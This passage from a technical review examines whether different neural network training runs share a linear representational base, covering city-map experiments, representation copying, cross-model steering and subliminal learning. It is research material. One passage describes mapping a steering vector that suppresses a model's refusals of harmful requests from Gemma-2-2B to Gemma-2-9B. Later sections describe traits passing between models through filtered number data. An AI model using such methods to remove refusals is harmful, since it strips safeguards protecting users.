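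Two neighbouring clusters $u$ and $v$ overlap in the tokens for which they are the two nearest clusters. Javidnia fitted a linear map on these tokens from the 32 coordinates of $u$ to those of $v$, and took the rotation closest to it, $Q_{vu}$, as the transport from $u$ to $v$. He also computed a reference rotation $P_{vu}$ from the two sets of axes alone. The mismatch $P_{vu}^\top Q_{vu}$ is the identity if the tokens' coordinates change exactly as the axes predict.

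Javidnia then multiplied the mismatches around closed loops of clusters and measured how far each product was from the identity, on a scale where a random rotation scores about 1. The average was 0.554 for Llama (over 84 loops), 0.690 for Qwen 2.5 3B and 0.546 for Gemma 2 2B. When he discarded the least reliable maps, the Llama average fell to 0.456, so part of the mismatch probably comes from estimation error, though only 17 loops remained.

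As a control, Javidnia replaced the local principal axes with random ones, and the measures changed substantially. The measures therefore depend on the directions in which each cluster's activations vary most, not only on the division of the activations into 128 clusters.

A mismatch around loops can occur even with one global coordinate system, as with the curved surface described earlier. It arises here because each cluster's description keeps only 32 of the 3,072 directions, and what it leaves out is correlated with what it keeps. If each cluster kept all 3,072, the fitted map would equal the reference exactly, and every loop would score zero apart from numerical error.

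The loop score also has a technical fault. Each mismatch is a rotation expressed in the axes of the cluster where the step begins, and Javidnia multiplies these rotations without converting from one cluster's axes to the next. The sign of a principal axis is arbitrary, yet reversing it can change the score of a loop that passes through its cluster. The comparison of two neighbouring clusters doesn't have this fault. In that comparison, the average difference between $Q$ and $P$ was 0.20, whereas two unrelated rotations would score about 0.71, so the local descriptions change only moderately between neighbours.

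Small changes between neighbouring clusters can still add up across all 128, which would raise the dimension $k$ that the shared-base hypothesis needs. A base with $k = 50$ must account for prose, web text and code with the same 50 directions. If different kinds of text need different sets of 32 directions, a single linear base for all of them must be much larger, even if a rotation matches two seeds perfectly.

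Javidnia's stability tests also vary a seed, but it controls only later steps of the analysis, which he reran without retraining the model. For example, his certified lower bound on interference between features applied to 34 or 35 of 40 clusters under five such seeds. This shows that the analysis is repeatable. To test the effect of training seeds, one would use the same tokens to build an atlas for each of two training runs with different seeds, then check whether the clusters contain the same tokens in both and whether a single rotation maps every cluster's axes from the first run to the second.

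## When the true structure is known, does every run find it?

For an ordinary language model, nobody knows what the vector $z(x)$ in the shared-base equation should contain, so researchers can only compare runs with each other. In a synthetic world, they choose the true structure before training and can compare every run with it. *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (Park, 2026) builds such a world from a map of cities. Almost every network trained on it contains the map in some form. But networks with nearly equal training loss differ greatly in what they can learn next, and it isn't yet clear whether they differ in geometry or only in coordinates.

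### Cities known only through their relations

Park placed 5,075 real cities on a flat map, using ten times their longitude and latitude as coordinates, and added 100 invented cities in the Atlantic, called Atlantis, for a total of 5,175. The model reads statements such as "dist(c_0865,c_4879)=769" one character at a time and never sees the coordinates. The four-digit city names are random, so they give no hint of location. The statements come from seven tasks: distance, angle, perimeter, the area of a triangle, compass direction, whether a city lies inside the outline of several others, and whether two line segments cross.

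Two numbers per city are enough to answer every question, so the true base has $k = 2$. Park trained six-layer transformers of width 128 and recorded layer 5 activations at the last digit of each city's name and at the comma after it, which gives 256 numbers per city. A linear regression on these numbers recovered the coordinates almost perfectly after training on any single task except crossing, which the model failed to learn when it was the only task.

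The regression predicts the map from the activations, but the shared-base hypothesis also requires the map to account for the activations. A network could store the map in 2 of the 256 dimensions and fill the other 254 with structure specific to its seed, and the regression would still be perfect. When Park rotated the plots to look along other directions, the networks differed substantially. Some of the extra structure was unrelated to geography. For example, cities whose names begin with 0 formed separate clusters, perhaps because no numerical answer begins with 0. Park left these cities out of the comparisons.

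### More tasks, more similar maps

Networks trained on different single tasks arranged the same cities very differently. The distance task produced long threads, the angle task produced a two-dimensional sheet, the compass-direction task produced separate clusters, and the inside task produced a diffuse cloud. These patterns were fairly consistent across three seeds, but representational similarity (CKA) still varied substantially between seeds of the same task, and it fell as low as 0.48 between tasks.

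Training networks on two tasks at once raised CKA above 0.84 between networks for all the task pairs that Park compared, including pairs with no task in common. CKA was at least 0.89 between two seeds trained on the same pair of tasks. Adding a third task raised CKA only slightly in layers 4 to 6, where the average between networks with no shared task levelled off at about 0.85.

Neither chance nor the shared city names can explain these scores. With about 4,500 cities and at most 256 effective dimensions, unrelated representations would have an average CKA of no more than about 0.06. The networks that failed to learn crossing received the same city names and had a CKA near zero.

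Park regards the result as partial support for the multitask explanation of convergence, which Huh and colleagues proposed along with the Platonic hypothesis. The more tasks a network must learn, the fewer representations can serve them all. In the city tasks, for example, rotating or shifting the whole map preserves distances, and scaling it uniformly still preserves angles. Stretching the map to twice its width and half its height preserves triangle areas but changes distances, so a network that must report both can't rely on such a map without correcting it.

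A linear transformation and a shift can undo all of these distortions, so the distortions may lower CKA without being evidence against a shared base. Suppose one run's map varies equally in width and height, and another run's map is the same except twice as wide and half as tall. Their CKA is 0.75, although a two-by-two matrix converts one map into the other exactly.

Ambiguity in the data is probably not the main reason for the low scores, though. Fewer maps fit a set of distances than fit a set of angles or areas, yet the networks trained on distance agreed least with the others. The geometry seems to depend more on how a network computes its answers than on which maps fit the data.

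The experiment also confounds task diversity with the number of distinct statements. Every network was trained on 42 million statements, but each task supplied only one million distinct ones, so a two-task network got twice as many distinct statements, each half as often. Park attributes the convergence to task diversity and not just to data quantity. Training a single-task network on two million distinct statements would test this.

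### Seeds that settle on different frequencies

*Context Staircase* (2026) reports a difference between seeds that may be harder to remove. It studies token embeddings, the vectors a network assigns to its tokens before any further processing. The tokens have a fixed structure, which the paper calls a signature, and Fourier analysis splits it into waves of different frequencies. The frequency that the embeddings matched best varied across ten seeds, even though the data, architecture and training settings were the same.

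In the simplest case, frequency $k$ places token $j$ of $n$ on a circle at the angle $2\pi kj/n$. Going from frequency 1 to frequency 2 doubles every angle, as in the earlier example with five labels. With five or more tokens, no linear map from one circle to the other explains any of the variance. The two runs would then have learned different parts of one known structure, and no linear base would cover both.

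But each run might keep several frequencies and make one of them stronger. A linear map could then rescale them to match across runs, so the runs would still share a base. Knowing which frequency fits best doesn't distinguish these cases. To do that, one would have to fit a linear map between two seeds' embeddings and measure the remaining error.

### 278 runs with nearly the same loss

*Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, by Yang and Park, uses the city world to test whether such differences matter later. The researchers trained 278 networks on seven geometric tasks, varying only the seed, which set the initial weights and the order of the data. Half the examples contained only statements about the cities, and the other half also introduced temporary places with written coordinates. The final losses all fell within a 5% band.

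Yang and Park then fine-tuned each network, training it further to give the signed angle between two line segments, each joining two cities. An answer within 10 degrees counted as correct. Each fine-tuning example used four cities from the Americas or four from the rest of the world, while the test combined cities from both groups. A network with a usable map of the whole world should be able to handle these combinations.

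Accuracy on the mixed questions ranged from 0.07 to 0.50. Guessing scores 0.06, and always giving the most common angle scores 0.10. Networks that never saw the two groups together reached at most 0.20, so Yang and Park counted only scores above 0.205 as generalisation. Of the 278 runs, 62 passed this threshold and 15 reached 0.30. The median run scored 0.89 on new questions within one group, so most runs learned the task but could not extend it to mixed questions.

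The loss before fine-tuning only weakly predicts which runs will succeed. Its correlation with later generalisation was $r = -0.41$, accounting for about 17% of the variance. The 27 runs with the lowest loss included 2 of the 15 best, compared with an average of 1.5 in a random draw. In a stricter comparison, Yang and Park fine-tuned 266 runs from the checkpoint where each first reached the same loss, and accuracy still ranged from 0.08 to 0.45.

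However, 0.07 and 0.50 are the extremes, and each score is the best a run reached at any point in fine-tuning. In a random sample of 43 runs, each fine-tuned with ten different seeds, the standard deviation between pretraining runs was only 0.036. The pretraining seed still explained 74% of the variance, so the differences were reproducible even though most were small.

Yang and Park also paired the initial weights from each of ten runs with the data order from each of the ten. Neither the initial weights nor the data order alone predicted how well a new combination would do. Because each combination was run only once, this is modest evidence that a good outcome depends on how the two interact.

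### Supplying the true map

To test whether the right geometry is enough, the researchers supplied it directly. A learned linear map turned each city's two coordinates into a 128-dimensional vector, which they added to the residual stream at the last digit of the city's name, before every layer except the first. They did this throughout pretraining and fine-tuning. Accuracy on mixed questions rose from 0.17 to 0.90.

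In a control, each city received the coordinates of another city chosen at random. These vectors still identified each city consistently, but accuracy stayed at 0.17. The benefit therefore comes from the geometry, not from giving each city a clear label. The experiment used separate code, eight partly different tasks and different training settings, so its 0.17 isn't comparable with the scores of the 278 runs.

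The result shows that a correct map in an accessible linear form is enough for good generalisation. The poor runs may also contain a correct map, but in a form that is hard to use in fine-tuning.

### Copying a representation or copying behaviour

Yang and Park next tried to move a good representation into a poor run. They continued the poor run's pretraining on ordinary text with a penalty on the distance between its layer-5 activations and those of a good run, the teacher:

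$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert h_5(x;\theta) - h_5(x;\theta_{\text{teacher}})\rVert^2 .$$

They kept this penalty during fine-tuning. For comparison, they trained the same poor run to match the teacher's output probabilities instead. The last row below shows a network whose pretraining never included the two groups of cities together.

| Recipient | Plain fine-tuning | Teacher's behaviour copied | Teacher's representation copied |
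|---|---|---|---|
| Poor run 1 | 0.096 | 0.073 | 0.280 |
| Poor run 2 | 0.075 | 0.073 | 0.271 |
| Run with separate groups | 0.080 | 0.078 | 0.320 |

In the first run, copying the teacher's behaviour brought the outputs closer to the teacher's (the Kullback–Leibler divergence fell from 0.060 to 0.026) but didn't improve generalisation. Even at five times the weight, generalisation reached only 0.11. Two networks can therefore produce similar outputs on the pretraining text and still differ in something that matters for a new task.

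The advantage of copying the representation depends heavily on keeping the penalty during fine-tuning. When the researchers dropped it for fine-tuning, one recipient peaked at 0.20 and fell back to 0.13, and the other reached 0.10. Each result comes from a single run, but the copied geometry doesn't seem to last without the penalty. Because the penalty covers every token of the text at layer 5, the second-to-last layer, the recipient copies most of the teacher's intermediate results as well as its map of the cities.

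In a larger test, Yang and Park copied 274 teacher runs one at a time into the same poor run. All 274 improved its score, so part of the gain doesn't require a good teacher. The gain correlated at 0.70 with how well the teacher generalised when a penalty slowed changes to the teacher's own layer 5 during fine-tuning. In a test with 29 teachers, the gain didn't rise with the teacher's score under plain fine-tuning ($r = -0.21$), perhaps because such fine-tuning can reshape a good representation until it no longer helps.

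### Two maps that fine-tuning cannot merge

The run with separate groups comes from an experiment designed to produce local charts. Yang and Park pretrained networks on data in which no statement related the Americas to the rest of the world. The networks learned a map for each group, but the data only weakly constrained how the two maps fit together. None of the 30 fine-tuning runs from these networks scored above 0.205 on mixed questions.

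The researchers then provided the missing relations by training on all seven original tasks with cities from both groups. The maps spread into each other but didn't merge, and none of 25 later runs passed the threshold. Copying the layer-5 representation of a network pretrained on mixed groups raised accuracy to 0.32, as the table shows. The architecture can represent a joint map, but ordinary training didn't build one after the two maps had formed.

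Park had found a related problem when adding the Atlantis cities to a network already trained on the other 5,075. After fine-tuning on angles, the network could use the new cities in every task, but after fine-tuning on distances it could use them only for distances. When the fine-tuning data included distances, a linear readout fitted to the old cities located Atlantis with errors nearly ten times as large as when the data didn't. A network trained on Atlantis from the start placed it correctly. New inputs can therefore end up with their own coordinates even in a network with a good map of everything else.

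These are local charts within one network, and they are caused by the data or the order in which it arrived, not by the seed. Two seeds trained on separate groups might still share a single linear base. For example, suppose $z$ has four entries, with a city's coordinates in the first two if it is in the Americas and in the last two otherwise. If every run keeps its two maps in separate directions, one matrix can convert both maps from one run to another. If both maps instead lie in the same plane, at an angle to each other that depends on the seed, each group needs its own matrix. Yang and Park test whether a readout fitted to one group works on the other, but this can't distinguish the two cases because the readout fails in both.

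### Could a linear map remove the differences?

The same uncertainty affects the main result. Differences between the 278 runs count against a shared base only if a linear map can't remove them. Yang and Park don't report a fitted linear map, rotation or CKA between the runs. Their copying penalty compares raw activations, so it would be large even if the recipient's activations were an exact rotation of the teacher's. Copying therefore transfers the teacher's coordinates along with its geometry, and the experiment can't show which of them helps.

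A rotation alone is an unlikely explanation, given the symmetry argument. Yang and Park used a variant of Adam, so orientation could have some effect, but it would be surprising if it made a failing run succeed.

Unequal scaling is a much better candidate. Suppose one run stores latitude at a tenth of the scale of longitude. A linear map corrects this exactly, so the run still has the shared base. But a readout trained by plain gradient descent would learn to use latitude a hundred times more slowly than longitude, because the gradient on the latitude weight is ten times smaller and each change to that weight has a tenth of the effect on the output. The run could then generalise badly even though it contains both coordinates.

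Yang and Park's measurements of the runs before fine-tuning are inconclusive. They tried several summaries of the layer-5 geometry, including its effective number of dimensions and how well a linear readout recovers the coordinates within a group or across groups, but none had a correlation with later generalisation stronger than 0.16 in either direction. A better predictor was how well a linear readout at the equals sign recovered the answer to the new task. Its correlation with generalisation was 0.32 under plain fine-tuning and 0.64 under fine-tuning that slowed changes to layer 5. Good runs may therefore differ from poor ones mainly in what they compute from the map.

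To distinguish between the explanations, one could fit the best linear map from a poor run's layer-5 activations to a good run's, apply it to the poor run's activations, and use the result as the target for copying. This target has the good run's scales and orientation but contains only information already in the poor run. If it helps as much as the good run's real activations, the two runs shared a base and differed in coordinates. If it helps much less, the good run has structure that the poor one lacks.

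### The same procedure in Pythia

Yang and Park repeated the copying experiment on the ten public seeds of Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M. The fine-tuning text gave the city where each of 400 invented people lived and the country of each city. For only 240 of the people, it also included questions about the country where the person lives. Yang and Park tested each network with this question about the other 160, so the network had to combine two facts it had learned separately.

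After plain fine-tuning, the seeds scored between 0.21 and 0.32 at 160 million parameters and between 0.30 and 0.54 at 410 million. The researchers then copied representations from strong seeds into weak ones. The control instead used the weak seed's own original activations as the target, which limits how far fine-tuning can change those activations. The table averages deep-layer results over four fine-tuning seeds. The 410M rows use a penalty weight of 0.1 and have two scores in the last column, one for each teacher.

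| Recipient and layer | Plain fine-tuning | Own activations as target | Strong seed's activations as target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160M, layer 10 of 12 | 0.222 | 0.256 | 0.403 |
| 410M, first recipient, layer 22 of 24 | 0.278 | 0.417 | 0.494 and 0.562 |
| 410M, second recipient, layer 22 of 24 | 0.370 | 0.361 | 0.542 and 0.497 |

At layers 20 and 22 of the larger model, every treated run beat every control run in 22 of 24 combinations of teacher, recipient, layer and weight. Copying layer 2 of the smaller model or layer 16 of the larger one did little better than the control. The researchers moved to deeper layers and weaker penalties after an earlier attempt at layers 8 and 12 of the larger model, with stronger penalties, failed. When the recipient copied the teacher's behaviour, the two agreed on the next token 92% to 96% of the time, but accuracy was close to that of plain fine-tuning.

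The effect is large enough to take seriously, but its cause is less clear than in the city world. Yang and Park chose the teachers by how well they scored when fine-tuning could change their representations only slowly. Under plain fine-tuning, one of the two 410M teachers scored only 0.30, no better than the weakest recipient. The experiment also lacks a control with a weak seed as the teacher. Since every teacher helped in the city world, some of the gain in Pythia may occur with any other seed as the target.

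The two failed 410M runs in the public collection, seeds 3 and 4, are another possible problem. Yang and Park fine-tuned all ten seeds and picked low-scoring ones as recipients, but they don't say which seeds they picked. If the recipients include the failed runs, copying may have repaired damage from unstable training rather than made up for an ordinary difference between seeds.

### Traces of earlier training

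In *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence*, Mutlu (2026) kept the initial weights fixed and reversed the order of whole tasks. In each of 20 pairs, one small image classifier learned the handwritten digits 0 to 4 and then 5 to 9, and the other learned them in the opposite order. Both then trained on all ten digits, with the same batches in the same order.

Mutlu measured the remaining difference by

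$$H = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\mathrm{CKA}_{\text{conv2}} + \mathrm{CKA}_{\text{fc1}}\right),$$

where conv2 is the second convolutional layer and fc1 is the last hidden layer. Two networks counted as matched in behaviour when both had an accuracy of at least 97% and their accuracies differed by at most 0.2 percentage points. Sixteen pairs reached this point within 10,000 updates of the common training. Their average $H$ was 0.139, and they still gave different answers for about 3% of the test images.

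Longer training didn't remove the difference. In five new pairs, $H$ was 0.153 after 10,000 common updates and 0.190 after 50,000. The increase was uncertain with so few pairs, so Mutlu doesn't claim that $H$ keeps growing. The difference also didn't depend on learning separate sets of digits. When both early tasks contained all ten digits, upright in one and rotated by 90 degrees in the other, all five pairs matched in behaviour and $H$ averaged 0.162.

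In another control, Mutlu replaced ReLU with LeakyReLU, which lets a small gradient through where ReLU blocks it. This lowered $H$ after 50,000 updates from 0.155 to 0.115, and it fell in all five pairs. Neurons that stop learning under ReLU may therefore preserve some of the early history, although the average reduction wasn't statistically significant on a conventional test.

The score doesn't show that the two histories gave the networks different information about the digits. New linear classifiers trained on the last hidden layer, with 500 examples per digit, did almost equally well on both networks in a pair. With only 50 examples per digit, they differed by about 0.6 percentage points. The networks may therefore contain the same information but arrange it so that one is slightly easier to learn from.

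Mutlu is careful about the limits of the study, which uses one simple dataset, one small network and one similarity measure. Persistence through 50,000 updates doesn't prove permanence, and a non-zero $H$ doesn't prove that the networks occupy separate regions of weight space. Two further problems affect what the result means here:

- There is no control pair with the same task order but differently shuffled batches in the early phases. Such a pair would also drift apart, so $H$ may measure general divergence in training instead of a lasting trace of which task came first.
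- Mutlu used no weight decay and fitted no linear map. As in the linear autoencoders of Shi and colleagues, part of the difference may therefore be a stretching that a linear map would undo.

An $H$ of 0.139 means an average CKA of 0.86. Park treats a CKA of about 0.85 as evidence of convergence, while Mutlu treats 0.86 as evidence that convergence failed. The networks and data are too different to compare the numbers directly, but a CKA of this size isn't enough by itself to show whether runs converged.

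### Would broader training restore agreement?

A defender of the shared base can reply that these small networks, trained on narrow data, have many possible solutions, and that larger networks trained on a wide range of human text would have far fewer. Park's results partly support this, since training on a second task made networks agree more closely across both tasks and seeds.

But the 278 runs had already learned seven tasks. Their training also left little doubt about the map, since it used about 7 million examples, half of them purely about the cities, to determine just 10,350 coordinates. The data didn't determine how a network should store the map and compute with it. More facts about the cities wouldn't necessarily settle that, but tasks that use the map in new ways might.

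The evidence on model size is mixed. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, found that the output probabilities of larger language models grow more alike across seeds late in training, while those of smaller models never do. Outputs also agreed more for frequent words than for rare ones. These results favour the reply, but the study measured outputs, and models with similar outputs can have different representations.

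In the Pythia experiment, the spread between seeds after plain fine-tuning was wider at 410 million parameters than at 160 million, although the two failed runs may have caused this. Doubling the width of Park's network, which roughly quadrupled its parameters, didn't stop the distance task from interfering with the new cities. Neither result rules out convergence at much larger scales. A direct test would be to repeat the 278-run experiment with different numbers of tasks and different widths, and check whether the spread in later generalisation shrinks along with the error of the best linear map between runs.

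## Can a direction or module found in one run be used in another?

Yang and Park trained a poor run to copy a good representation. In a stricter test, researchers take a steering vector, a classifier or a set of later layers from one run, insert it into another without changing the receiving network, and check whether it still works.

Three methods can be tried for using a direction or module from one run in another. The first is to use it unchanged, which works only if both runs have the same coordinates. McCann's steering vectors failed this test across Pythia-70m seeds. The second is to fit a map between the runs beforehand, on inputs that both have processed, which allows their coordinates to differ. The third is to describe each input by its similarities to a fixed set of reference inputs, called anchors, which requires no fitted map.

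### Angles to a few anchors

Maiorca calls this description a relative representation. With anchors $a_1, \dots, a_K$, run $s$ represents input $x$ as

$$r_s(x) = \big[\cos(h_s(x), h_s(a_1)),\ \dots,\ \cos(h_s(x), h_s(a_K))\big].$$

Suppose run 1 represents three anchors as $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(4,3)$, and a new input as $(3,4)$. The cosines between the input and the anchors are 0.60, 0.80 and 0.96. Run 2 rotates every vector by a quarter turn and doubles its length, so the anchors become $(0,2)$, $(-2,0)$ and $(-6,8)$, and the input becomes $(-8,6)$. The cosines stay the same, so a classifier trained on run 1's cosines can take run 2's as input without adjustment.

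The cosines match only because the two runs differ by a rotation and a uniform change of scale. If run 2 instead doubles the first coordinate and leaves the second unchanged, the cosines become 0.83, 0.55 and 0.97, and the input seems closer to the first anchor than to the second. A matrix still converts one run's coordinates into the other's exactly, so the cosines with the anchors can differ between runs even when the runs share a base.

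The method also relies on a map, but without fitting one. When all vectors are scaled to unit length, the list of cosines is a matrix of anchor vectors multiplied by the input vector. If the anchors span the space, matching the two runs' lists determines one linear map between their unit vectors. The anchors play the same role as the paired inputs in a Procrustes fit, and good transfer across all inputs is evidence for one global map.

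### Stitching encoders to decoders

Maiorca tested this on image autoencoders trained from five seeds by connecting the encoder of one run to the decoder of another. The table gives the mean squared reconstruction error in thousandths, averaged over four image datasets. A variational autoencoder is an autoencoder whose training also regularises the hidden space.

| Autoencoder | What the decoder receives | Encoder from the same run | Encoder from another run |
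|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Activations | 1.58 | 100.56 |
| Ordinary | Cosines to anchors | 2.78 | 8.16 |
| Variational | Activations | 2.84 | 91.27 |
| Variational | Cosines to anchors | 5.22 | 14.97 |

Anchors removed most of the error that stitching added, but the total was still nearly three times that of an encoder and decoder from the same run. Even without stitching, the autoencoders reconstructed less well when their decoders used cosines. Since these networks used cosines throughout training, the method itself may have made their angles more alike.

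Tests with frozen, pretrained encoders avoid this problem. Maiorca trained a classifier to tell positive from negative product reviews in English, then gave it encodings from models for other languages, with translated reviews as anchors. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 90 for English, 83 for Spanish, 78 for French and 66 for Japanese. When the classifier used the activations themselves, its scores for the three other languages were between 44 and 54, about as good as guessing.

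Transfer was weaker on ImageNet, a set of pictures in 1,000 classes. With four image encoders of different designs, classifiers scored 73 to 82 on cosines from their own encoder but 31 to 62 on cosines from another. The encoders therefore share much of their geometry, but a rotation doesn't capture everything the classifiers use. Maiorca also found that the best similarity measure varied between pairs of models, and he offers no theorem predicting which pairs will align.

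### Steering a large model with a small one

Bello and colleagues fitted affine maps from Google's Gemma-2-2B to Gemma-2-9B, using ten million tokens of text for the base models. They then built steering vectors on the small model, mapped them to the large one, and compared their effects with those of vectors built directly on the large model.

The researchers built one vector to stop the model from refusing harmful requests, using 128 ordinary and 128 harmful prompts. They tested it at several strengths, with 15 harmful prompts at each. The mapped vector had about the same effect as the native one. On a larger set of multiple-choice tasks, mapped and native vectors shifted the model's preference between answers in closely correlated ways.

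This is good evidence that some behavioural directions survive an affine map. But a mapped vector can work even if it points only roughly the right way, so the test says little about how accurately the map converts other activations. The comparison also needs controls, such as a vector sent through a map fitted on shuffled tokens. The constant shift in the map raises a further question. A steering vector is a difference between two averages, so the shift $p$ should cancel:

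$$(Ah_1 + p) - (Ah_2 + p) = A(h_1 - h_2).$$

Bello and colleagues nevertheless add $p$ to the mapped vector. Steering with $p$ alone would show whether it contributes to the effect.

Their other evidence, that the two models' SAE dictionaries are almost linearly related, is much less convincing. They regressed the small model's 16,384 decoder directions on the large model's and got an error norm of about 114, far lower than for random matrices. But decoder directions in this SAE collection have unit length, so the small model's dictionary has a norm of only 128. The regression therefore left 79% of the dictionary's squared length unexplained, and regressing unrelated random unit vectors in the same dimensions would leave about 78%. The random matrices probably had larger errors only because their entries were larger. The regression also pairs features by their index, which is arbitrary in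 an SAE.

The two models have the same tokenizer, and Google trained both by distillation, in which a model learns from a larger model's output probabilities. They could therefore be more similar than models trained independently. According to Bello and colleagues, concurrent work by Oozeer and colleagues reported mixed or negative results for affine maps.

Some of the shared geometry is already present in the token embeddings. Embeddings from different language models often have similar relative orientations, and they lie near surfaces with fewer dimensions than the full space. Some tokens also form local clusters with a coherent meaning. Because of these similarities, a linear map can transfer steering vectors between models of different widths. Models in one family often share a vocabulary, so each token's embeddings in two models can be used as a pair to fit the map.

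### One rotation between two languages

Models trained on different languages have less in common than models that differ only in their random seed. In *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026) compared Goldfish models, each trained on a single language. The main versions have 125 million parameters and the same architecture, but different vocabularies and training corpora.

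For each of 36 language pairs, the researchers used about 5,000 sentences with their translations, 80% for fitting maps and 20% for testing. They measured how often a mapped sentence vector was closest to the vector of its translation.

| Map | Correct translation found | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2% | 2.258 |
| Rotation | 88.7% | 0.689 |
| Affine map | 81.4% | 0.439 |
| Small neural network | 80.9% | 0.456 |

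Zhou and colleagues conclude that a rotation is nearly sufficient. That is fair for finding translations, but the affine map had 36% less squared error, so a good part of the rotation's error is linearly predictable. The rotation may do better at retrieval because it preserves angles, while an affine map can shrink the small differences between similar sentences.

The agreement depends on meaning. At the last layer, CKA averaged 0.78 for matching sentences and 0.17 when the researchers shuffled the translations. The matching-sentence score grew with the amount of training text and was higher between related languages, for example 0.82 for English and German but 0.64 for Chinese and Arabic. Among five models of about a billion parameters from different research groups, CKA averaged 0.71 for matching sentences and 0.18 for shuffled ones.

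The researchers then tested whether one model could use another's activations. They gave the English model a prompt such as "The capital of France is" and took its activations at the country's name. They rotated these activations and inserted them, from a chosen layer onward, into a German model processing a prompt about a different country. They counted a success if this raised the probability of the capital of the country in the English prompt.

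Rotated activations succeeded in 66% to 85% of cases across five target languages, compared with 76% to 98% for activations from the target model. Random vectors with the English model's mean and covariance succeeded about half the time, and unrotated activations did worse. The rotation came from whole-sentence averages, so its success on a single word in a new task is stronger evidence of transfer than retrieval alone.

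According to the paper's abstract, the prediction flips to the English model's answer in most cases, but the score counts any rise in that answer's probability as a success, even if another answer remains more likely. Chance may also be above 50% for this test, because replacing "Germany" with any other country could make Berlin less likely and every other capital more likely. Inserting a third country's rotated activations would show how much of the success depends on transferring the right country.

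### Messages that only some networks can read

In *Portable Semantics, Private Dialects*, Marincat (2026) reports a case where fitted maps failed. He trained "societies" of four copies of the language model Qwen2.5-0.5B, which work in sequence on arithmetic word problems. Each copy sees only its part of the problem and passes a packet of two 896-dimensional vectors to the next. The packets carry a running value between 0 and 16. Training changes only a small adapter and the parts that write and read packets, while the language model's weights stay frozen.

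Within a society, packets with the same value were almost perfectly interchangeable, even between different problems. Marincat then transplanted packets between all 30 ordered pairs of six societies. For two societies with the same initial weights but different data orders, transplanted packets worked in both directions without any map, with an accuracy of 1.00. Another such pair was partly compatible, with a lowest score of 0.75 in one direction and 0.875 in the other.

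None of the 26 directions between different initialisations passed his test, which required an accuracy of at least 0.90 in every condition. He fitted each map on nine of the 17 values and tested it on the other eight. Average accuracy on the held-out values was 0.04 without a map, 0.36 with a rotation, 0.20 with an affine map and 0.10 with a small neural network, compared with 0.06 for guessing.

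Of these results, this one most clearly favours run-specific coordinates, but it doesn't rule out a rotation. After centring, nine values span at most eight directions. If a society gives each value its own independent direction, those nine don't determine where a rotation should send the other eight. The test could then fail even between a society and an exactly rotated copy of itself. Running it on such a copy would show whether nine values are enough. Rotations reached 0.998 on the nine fitted values at new positions in the chain, so the societies share some structure. Marincat cautions that the failures don't prove alignment impossible.

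A shared initialisation does not guarantee compatibility either. In a later comparison, two societies started from identical weights and saw the same problems in the same order, but one could read the whole problem at every step, with markers on the text. Their packets were incompatible at the first two handovers and partly compatible at the last.

A learned module can hinder new learning even within its own network. In one society whose copies could all read the whole problem, packets with the same value were not interchangeable between problems. When Marincat trained this society on a new set of instructions, the society reached an accuracy of only 0.17 with its old communication parts, even when training could change them, and 0.86 with freshly initialised ones. This result comes from a single checkpoint. In two societies with interchangeable packets, keeping the old parts made little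 difference.

### Traits that pass through unrelated outputs

Cloud and colleagues reported a different kind of transfer in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (2026). In one experiment, they instructed a teacher model to love owls and had it generate sequences of numbers. A student fine-tuned on those numbers came to prefer owls too, although the researchers had filtered out any explicit reference to owls. This effect, which they called subliminal learning, occurred when both models started from the same weights, but their attempts to pass traits between independently initialised models failed.

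*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) describes a simpler version with handwritten digits. The network has one set of outputs for the digits and a second set, the "ghost" outputs, that receives no training signal in the teacher. The student starts from the teacher's initial weights and learns to reproduce only the teacher's ghost outputs on random noise. The student nevertheless gets better at recognising digits, an effect called subliminal learning.

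A short calculation explains why. Let $\theta_0$ be the shared initial weights and $\theta_0 + \Delta$ the teacher's final weights. For small $\Delta$, the teacher's outputs on the student's training inputs differ from the initial ones by about $J\Delta$, where $J$ contains the derivatives of those outputs with respect to the weights. If the student minimises half the squared difference from the teacher's outputs, its first gradient step is

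$$\delta = \eta J^\top J\Delta, \qquad \delta\cdot\Delta = \eta\lVert J\Delta\rVert^2 \ge 0,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. The student therefore never moves away from the teacher, and it moves toward the teacher whenever the training outputs register the teacher's change at all. This is true whatever the inputs are.

If $\Delta$ was itself a small gradient step that strengthened the trait, the student's step also strengthens it, to first order. An independently initialised student has different derivatives, so its step is not guaranteed to have this effect. The argument covers only one small step, and *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) points out that it doesn't guarantee alignment later in training. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) adds that a teacher that has moved further gives a clearer signal at first, but the student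 may recover a smaller share of the change.

Run-specific coordinates alone would not explain why the transfer depends on initialisation. By the symmetry argument, a student that started from a rotated copy of the teacher's initial weights and used plain gradient descent would acquire the trait just as well. If transfer fails between two runs, they must also differ in how a preference for owls affects the probabilities of numbers. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) similarly argues that teacher and student must share the structures that turn a bias into a change in outputs.

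Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, traced much of subliminal learning to a single direction, the average change in a teacher's activations when its instructions included the trait. Fine-tuning a student on numbers the teacher generated shifted the student's activations in nearly the same direction. Removing that direction from the teacher while it generated the numbers prevented nearly all the transfer.

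Blank and colleagues attribute the failure between models to differences in how models represent concepts in activation space. Their own test suggests that these differences are not the only cause. They steered each model with a vector built in its own coordinates and measured how well the steered model predicted another model's number sequences. Steering OLMo-3-7B with its own vectors made it worse at predicting numbers from Qwen2.5-7B. So even when two models have a direction for the same trait, steering along it can have different side effects on their outputs.

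### Subliminal learning without a shared start

In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (October 2026), Tang, Anand and Paulo show that shared initial weights aren't strictly necessary. They passed animal preferences through numbers between versions of Pythia-160M and between versions of OLMo-1B, then counted the students that gave the target animal a higher probability than any control student did. The table gives the median gain among those students, in percentage points. "Data" means the order of the training data for Pythia and the choice of corpus for OLMo.

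| Teacher and student share | Pythia: share of students | Pythia: gain | OLMo: share of students | OLMo: gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything (same model) | 97% | 35.3 | 86% | 9.6 |
| Initial weights only | 47% | 6.0 | 37% | 2.1 |
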